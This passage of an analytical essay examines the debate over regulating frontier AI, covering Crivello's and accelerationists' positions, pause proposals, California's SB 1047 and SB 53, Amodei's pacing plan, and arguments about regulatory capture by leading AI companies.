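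A serious objection to Crivello's kill switch is that whoever controlled it could close every AI business in the world, and a hacker would need to break into only one system. Crivello could answer that enforcing the restriction doesn't require searching basements, because so few companies make the chips. But that would hold only until ordinary computers catch up with those chips. He would then have to give up the restriction or extend it to everyone's laptop, and he did not tell Labenz which he would choose.

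Verdon's interview also supports Crivello's complaint that accelerationists call progress inevitable and then worry that regulation will kill it. Verdon said people don't have the power to stop progress, and then described a world government that would stifle it. He could reconcile the two claims by saying, as he did at one point, that some rebellious group will always carry on. But then a country that paused would lose its lead, humanity would still get the technology, and the dark age would be much less likely.

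Crivello has also been inconsistent. Early in the November 2023 interview, he consoled himself about self-driving cars by saying that "you can't really stop progress." About twelve minutes later, he told Labenz that progress is fragile and that societies have stopped it before.

### What has happened since

Early policy decisions favored the accelerationists. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered models based on their size rather than on whether they were used in high-risk settings. His objection was close to the application-based view that Crivello had rejected. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. Later that year California passed a milder law, SB 53, which applies to models above the same 10^26 threshold and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious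 incidents. Crivello had welcomed such reporting in 2023, but only as a first step.

Even if Meta had met Crivello's first demand, people could still download a model close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models on December 3. The best American one was about six months behind.

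In 2023 Crivello opposed a pause partly because he wanted Altman to stay ahead. In 2026 the laboratories began calling for slower AI development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him.

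*AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes dozens of politicians calling for new rules after a researcher left Anthropic over safety fears. The Hugging Face break-in had already caused alarm. These calls came without the catastrophe Crivello had predicted. But the United States still has no federal law like the ones he wanted, so he may yet be right that it will take a catastrophe to get one.

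The argument over a pause continues. The Future of Life Institute now wants a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and its statement has 134,015 signatures. At a DealBook event in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Max Hodak, who founded the brain-implant company Science, replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state."

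Searches have found no detailed proposals for restrictions from Crivello newer than those of June 2024, although he was more alarmed when he spoke to Labenz in July 2026. Verdon's interview with Manifold is probably later than his debate with Buterin, which a16z posted on April 9 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Verdon told Manifold that if the United States and China agreed to pause, both would secretly continue because there was too much to gain. He had become less hostile to central authority and accepted that some regulation might eventually make sense, but for now he thought "no regulation is best until we figure out" how the technology works. Crivello had given the same lack of understanding as his reason for keeping the weights locked up.

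## Whether regulation would only protect the leading companies

If nobody is allowed to publish a powerful model's weights, customers have to rent such models from the few companies that train them. Accelerationists suspect that those companies are aware of this advantage. Even someone who shared Crivello's fears could oppose regulation, believing it would mainly protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from new competitors.

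### The cartel warning

In May 2023, Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models. On a podcast that Fortune (2023) covered in July, Andreessen said, "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel." He expected rules like the ones Altman proposed to keep out anyone without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people."

Andreessen compared the push for AI regulation to Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it ruined lives, and bootleggers gained because the ban removed their legal competitors. In his comparison, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and the chief executives of the big AI companies are the bootleggers. His firm, a16z, later applied the same idea to consumer-safety groups, accusing some of taking money from corporations that want less competition.

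Troynikov raised a similar suspicion in the March 2023 debate that The Cognitive Revolution re-released. On "the least charitable reading," he said, the leading organizations were using safety to entrench their position. The timing bothered him because GPT-4 had been out for a while and he couldn't see what had changed since. He admitted the timing might be a coincidence but preferred to "stay paranoid."

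The pause letter was a poor example, though. The halt it called for would have stopped OpenAI, the leader, from training anything stronger than GPT-4, and Labenz thought it might let some rivals catch up a little. If anyone had a commercial motive for signing, it was OpenAI's competitors, and the signatories included Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, and Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

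Verdon worries about political power as much as about markets. He thinks fear of AI centralizes power, because frightened people will accept an authority they would normally refuse.

Regulation could protect the leading companies without any conspiracy, even if the people who wrote it wanted more competition. Suppose that tests, audits and lawyers cost $10 million for each new model. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance for one model. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend half, and its investors would probably put their money elsewhere. Regulators also need technical advice, and the leading companies employ many of the people who can give it.

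### Crivello's replies

Crivello first answered the charge in the debate with Troynikov. He was frustrated that people kept taking the least charitable view of each other, for example by dismissing someone as a competitor or an "incel." He pointed out that Yudkowsky was not a competitor and had been warning about AI for about 20 years.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since written that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and told them the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger models. Their account appears in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

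This is a good answer to people who think the companies invented the danger. But Andreessen could accept all of it. In his comparison to Prohibition, Yudkowsky is one of the Baptists, who supported the ban without profiting from it as the bootleggers did.

In November 2023 Crivello made a second argument, this time to Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. He said OpenAI's founders had started the company out of concern about AI risk, so if the concern was a ploy to capture regulators, it was "one hell of a plan." They would have had to create an industry to corner it years later. He was right about the timing. Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and called on governments to regulate it.

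People can start out sincere and later find that their fears are good for business. Crivello's argument makes a long-planned deception very unlikely, but we can infer little from it about what OpenAI's leaders would ask of a regulator once they had billions of dollars to protect.

Earlier in the same answer, he had conceded to Labenz that there would certainly be cartels, that vested interests would get involved, and that "we're going to screw up 90% of it." He had seen this happen at Uber. He still thought regulation was worth it because human extinction might be at stake.

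The argument over regulatory capture mixes up three questions: whether the people who warn about AI are sincere, whether they are right, and who would profit from the rules. Crivello's remarks about Yudkowsky and OpenAI mostly address the first. They do not show that the danger is real, and he conceded most of Andreessen's point about who would profit.

They still disagree about whether to accept regulation that is 90% botched. Crivello would accept it, and Andreessen would not. It would be well worth having if the botched 90% only wasted money and the other 10% prevented a catastrophe. But regulators might botch the useful part. They could license the leading companies, keep out everyone else, and fail to find out what the licensed companies were building. Crivello did not tell Labenz how to prevent that, though his own experience should have made him fear that outcome most.

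Crivello wants some of the concentration that worries Andreessen. He told Troynikov that each new superhuman AI is another pull of the trigger, and by that reasoning it is safer for fewer companies to build them. He has little to gain commercially from such concentration, because Lindy buys its models from the big laboratories and a cartel would presumably charge him more.

### "A corporate plot"

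By the time Crivello returned to this suspicion, it was shared by people well outside e/acc. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might just want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's AI adviser, has described a "doomer industrial complex" that uses fear to capture regulators.

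The accusations multiplied in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety fears and Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company had long faced accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Sacks also told CBS News that the worry was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

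Other critics agreed that the companies stood to gain, but they had different ideas about how:

- LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, described regulatory walls that rich companies can climb and newcomers cannot.
- Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was the wrong word, because big business had fathered the rules in the first place.
- Atal Ahmadzai argued in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) that corporations were creating a panic to get regulations that would protect the powerful.
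- Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, pointed out that a warning about extinction also advertises how powerful the product is.

According to a passage Crivello shared on X in mid-October, experts warn of deaths from AI because they believe the warnings. The news aggregator Digg lists his post as "The argument against treating AI safety warnings as a corporate plot." The wording and date suggest that the passage comes from Scott Alexander's essay of October 15, but this is unconfirmed.

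The first of Alexander's three arguments cites experts who have no company to promote. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points to Hinton and Bengio, and writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton did work at Google until 2023, when he quit to speak about the danger. Alexander notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

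Several people also gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions as well. If so, anyone who orchestrated Coxon's resignation would have needed someone willing to give up that much.

Alexander next extends Crivello's argument about OpenAI. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, talked with Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could avoid an arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. As Hedley remembered it, Greg Brockman, another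 OpenAI leader, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money.

That story is strong evidence of sincerity, because if safety had been a commercial trick, Brockman would have seen its value. But an accelerationist would notice that the plan was for leading companies to coordinate under official supervision. That is roughly what Andreessen means by a cartel, and the same companies would be in it even if their intentions were good.

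Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb," which is close to Crivello's joke about the long plan. The companies' behavior gives this argument some support. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, an odd choice if they wanted safety rules as a barrier to competitors. The argument is weaker against the charge of opportunism, because a company can oppose one bill and support another that suits it better.

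Dave Karpf had already made an objection that none of the three arguments refutes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but did not want him to decide how fast everyone else could go. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf blames the current situation on a few unrestrained companies racing for money and sees regulation as a way to change their incentives, so his distrust does not lead him to Andreessen's conclusion.

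### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Whether rules shut out startups depends largely on which companies they cover. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, and disclose the results. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, the testing rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that had $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion on AI research. Companies that only build on other companies' models, as Lindy does, would be exempt.

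Amodei has pointed to similar limits in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use a revenue threshold of $500 million. Lawfare notes that startups dispute his account of how well smaller companies fare. But a revenue threshold addresses much of the worry about fixed costs, because a startup doesn't pay them until it is large.

Sacks posted on X in October that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). It is unclear whether that draft keeps the revenue test. His complaint about startups is weak if it does, but he has a good case if the draft relies on computation alone, since 10^25 operations is only about half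 of outside estimates for GPT-4. Sacks puts the leading models at roughly 10^27, or 100 times the limit, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower such a limit over time, as Labenz and Crivello discussed in 2023. But as chips get cheaper, more startups can afford to exceed it, so it would also have to rise to keep them exempt, and a single limit can't meet both needs for long.

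On November 30 Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that he suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that he wanted the government to be able to block training or releases.

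Sacks replied on X that this was plainly "regulatory capture." He wrote that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. His point about custom models adds to the usual argument, because a company with 40 specialized models might need 40 audits, even if all of them together cost less to train than one of Anthropic's. VandeHei and Allen answered that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when people can download and alter them.

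His objection fits some parts of Amodei's plan much better than others. Audits and evaluators are relatively cheap for the largest companies. A waiting period hurts the company with the best model most, because that company has the most to gain from using the model in its own research and because the delay gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic would be among the first companies slowed by its own rule. It had already delayed work on its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen.

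Amodei has also rejected the premise of the regulatory capture argument, that regulation must concentrate AI in a few hands while its absence would distribute it widely. He called this a "false choice" in an undated reply on X to a user he addressed as Gavin, and wrote that many people outside Silicon Valley think of regulation as something that restrains corporations.

Crivello's latest known comment on the charge of regulatory capture is his October post. Andreessen's is a satirical post on X, which Coinlive summarizes without a date. In it, he made mock arguments against regulating AI, because it would suffocate garage startups and increase compliance costs, and for regulating it, because that would create a large new compliance industry.
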